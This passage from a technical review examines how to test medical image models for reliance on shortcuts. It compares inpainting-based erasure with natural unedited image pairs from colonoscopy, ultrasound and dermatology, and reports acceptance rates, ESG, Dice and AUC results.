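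The specialists said the finding was still present in 16 of 36 LaMa erasures. They accepted the other 20, including 5 on which they couldn't tell. They rejected 17 of 36 Stable Diffusion erasures. The team had decided in advance to accept a tool only if the upper 95 percent limit on its rejection rate was at most 10 percent. With 36 images, a tool could meet that requirement only if the specialists rejected none of its erasures.

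Some rejections may be false alarms, because the specialists also reported a finding in 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images. But many erasures probably left signs of the lesion. A brain tumour pushes nearby tissue aside and a breast mass can cast a shadow in ultrasound, and both signs may lie outside the mask.

Residue explains only part of the models' behaviour. The commercial models still reported the finding 43.3 percent of the time on the 20 accepted erasures (95 percent interval 31.7 to 56.1), compared with 64.6 percent on the 16 rejected ones. Leaving out the rejected erasures lowers the overall rate by roughly 10 points, from about 53 percent. MedScope-4B reported the finding on 1 of the 20 accepted erasures and 3 of the 16 rejected ones.

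These results are interim and rest on one reader for each type of image. The gastroenterologist is also an author of the study. An earlier round with two trainee physicians gave weaker support. On the 10 erasures in which neither trainee saw the finding, the commercial models reported it 26 percent of the time, with an interval from 10 to 42 percent. The team had required a lower limit above 20 percent, which only the specialists' round met.

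Garcia and colleagues ran a smaller blind test on mammograms. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 images with the lesion inpainted, mixed with 30 real healthy mammograms. The radiologist scored each image from 1 to 5, first for the realism of the whole image and then for how healthy the tissue looked inside a marked box.

The radiologist mostly gave both kinds of image a 2 or a 3 for realism, with the edited ones slightly lower. Inside the box, most ratings were 3 or 4, and the real tissue again scored higher. The radiologist had similar doubts about the real images, and criticised the collection for low contrast and for cutting off parts of the breast. Without the 30 real mammograms for comparison, a realism score of 2 or 3 would have looked like a failure of the inpainting. With one reader and 30 real images, though, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

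A dermatologist can readily see that the end of a ruler is still in the picture, or that a filled lesion border looks wrong. This should be easier than deciding whether a subtle tumour has been removed, so acceptance rates for ruler removal may well be higher. But a dermatologist can judge only whether the new border is plausible for a mole, not whether it matches the mole's real border.

Readers also cannot reliably detect changes in noise. The specialists separated edited images from unedited ones with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.68 in their own fields. The trainees had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, and hardly agreed with each other on which images had been edited. The ResNet-18 reached 0.826 on a similar task.

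In the mammogram study, Garcia and colleagues shrank the images to fit 512 × 512 pixels for inpainting and then enlarged them to 1,520 × 912, which removes grain finer than about three pixels. If the real mammograms kept their full resolution, a network could probably have told them from the inpainted ones by fine detail alone, even though the radiologist rated the two groups similarly.

Testers can also check an edit with a trained classifier, which is cheaper than hiring specialists, but the result depends on the classifier. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that redraws a chest X-ray with one attribute changed, without a mask. For edits to effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the team's own classifiers classified the edit as successful in 66 percent of images, while six publicly available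 classifiers did so in 32 to 47 percent of the same images. All six ranked the competing generators in much the same order, so such checks are more useful for choosing an editing method than for measuring how often it works.

### Unedited pairs from colonoscopy

The surest way to avoid fill error is to use unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from 46 colonoscopy videos. One frame of each pair showed a polyp, and the other came from the same video, usually 10 to 30 seconds earlier, with no polyp marked nearby. The natural ESG is the share of polyp-free frames that the model labels as having no polyp, minus the share of polyp frames that it labels the same way.

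| Model | ESG on edited images | Polyp frames not denied | Polyp-free frames denied | Natural ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 0.758 | 37.9% | 86.4% | 0.243 |
| The same model before training | 0.338 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 0.243 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.470 | 68.0% | 78.6% | 0.466 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.329 | 70.9% | 73.8% | 0.447 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.306 | 64.1% | 68.0% | 0.320 |

(The first column covers all types of image, the others only colonoscopy.)

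Training on edited images had more than doubled the model's ESG on edited images, but it made no difference on these real pairs. Even so, the earlier result may not have come from detecting edits. MedScope-4B was correct on most polyp-free frames. Its main problem was missing most of the polyps in the video frames, although it had been correct on 96 percent of the colonoscopy images with a polyp in the main test. Gurram and colleagues suggest that training on erased images may stop a model from guessing from context without teaching it what a polyp looks like.

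A further experiment compared the two kinds of training data and found that each mainly improved the ESG on the test built from the same kind of image. Early versions of the model had a natural ESG of 0.214 without either kind, 0.223 with edited images, 0.563 with unedited colonoscopy frames and 0.505 with both. On the edited test images, the ESG was 0.744 with both kinds but only 0.260 with unedited frames alone.

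A later model trained on both kinds also did well at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Its natural ESG on 116 pairs was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon, though the difference from Gemini could be due to chance. So the benefit of unedited training images extended beyond the hospitals they came from.

Unedited pairs also have errors. The camera moves between the two frames, and the lighting and the cleanliness of the bowel can change. Some frames treated as polyp-free may contain a small polyp, because the dataset marks only polyps that doctors removed. The equivalent for artifacts would be two photographs of the same mole taken a few seconds apart, one with a ruler and one without.

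The colonoscopy results are a reason for caution when retraining a classifier on generated images and then testing it with the same generator. Xing and colleagues audited effusion classifiers for a suspected shortcut, the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, which is often different for patients too ill to stand. They trained ten classifiers on increasingly biased data and used their generator to switch the direction in test images.

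The share of predictions that changed rose from 11 percent for the unbiased classifier to 47 percent for the most biased one. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers, so it gave little sign of the growing shortcut. Switching the direction alters the whole image, so a control fill elsewhere is impossible. The unbiased classifier serves a similar purpose, since its 11 percent is roughly how often the edit changes predictions when there is no shortcut to learn.

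Adding direction-switched images to the most biased training data lowered the rate to 11.5 percent. (In this comparison the paper gives 59.3 percent for the untreated classifier, not 47.) The classifier may have stopped relying on the direction, or it may have learned to ignore only this generator's version of the change while still responding to real differences between the two kinds of X-ray. Repeating the audit with a second generator, or with real X-rays of the same patients taken both ways, would help show which explanation is correct.

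### The same image with and without the artifact

Ultrasound recordings can provide nearly ideal pairs. The sonographer freezes the picture before adding text and calipers, so a screen recording captures the same image with and without these marks. Lin and colleagues collected 110 such recordings, ran their segmentation network on the frames, and used the Dice score to compare its outlines in the first and last frames of each annotation process. A network unaffected by the marks would score close to 100.

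| View | Trained on images with marks | Trained on images with the marks inpainted |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 89.1 (14.9) | 98.4 (1.3) |
| Abdomen | 94.8 (12.6) | 98.5 (1.9) |
| Femur | 91.5 (19.6) | 95.4 (8.9) |
| Cervix | 82.4 (10.1) | 97.0 (1.2) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations. Since Dice can't exceed 100, a standard deviation of 19.6 around a mean of 91.5 suggests that the femur outline stayed almost the same in most recordings and changed drastically in a few. The average understates how serious the problem would be for the patients affected.

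This is strong evidence of reliance on the marks, because the anatomy doesn't change and there is no fill. The second network is a useful control for small differences between video frames, which seem to lower performance by only a few points. It also stayed steady when real marks appeared, although it was trained on images where fills had replaced them. Nauta and colleagues' retrained skin classifier did much worse in the equivalent test, where a third of its predictions changed when they pasted in patches.

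The Dice score between two outlines measures how far they differ but not which one is more accurate, so it can't be compared directly with the drop in accuracy Lin and colleagues found after inpainting their test images. The recordings could still be used to measure fill error, by inpainting the marks in the last frame and comparing the resulting outline with the one from the first frame, which shows what was under the marks.

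There are also paired images of the same skin lesion with and without an artifact. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) used one marked and one unmarked image of each of the 130 lesions from the surgical-ink study, 23 of which were malignant. They made the ruler pairs by digitally superimposing rulers on the unmarked images. In describing the ink pairs, they don't specify whether all the ink was on the patient's skin or some was added to the images afterwards.

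The two kinds of pair have different errors. A second photograph shows real ink, but the camera may have shifted or pressed harder on the skin. A composite keeps every other pixel the same, but it lacks the shadow and the dent in the skin that a real ruler leaves. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite earlier work that found no statistically significant difference between superimposed and real rulers. That is reassuring, but a small study could miss a real difference.

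The classifiers were deliberately trained on skewed data. The training set for the ink test left out benign images with ink and included many extra copies of malignant images with ink. The training set for the ruler test was skewed in the same way. Ink lowered the AUC from 0.990 to 0.902, and rulers lowered it from 0.999 to 0.831. The 23 malignant and 107 benign lesions form 2,461 malignant-benign pairs. The classifier ranked about 25 of these pairs wrongly without ink and 241 with it. For rulers, the number rose from about 2 to 416.

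Even these large drops may understate the effect on the outputs. Every lesion in the marked set has ink, and AUC depends only on how the lesions are ranked. If ink raised every melanoma probability by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change, although many benign moles might cross the decision threshold. The mean signed difference between the paired images would measure this shift.

Testers can also use these pairs to calibrate an inpainting method before applying it to images that have no unmarked version. Suppose a classifier returns 0.60 for a lesion with ink, 0.45 for the unmarked image and 0.35 after the ink is inpainted. Reliance is 0.15 and fill error is 0.10, so a removal test alone would give a gap of 0.25. A tester could add a control fill to the marked image and check how close the corrected estimate comes to 0.15. If it were consistently close across all 130 lesions, the tester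 would have good reason to trust the correction for that classifier, artifact and inpainting method.
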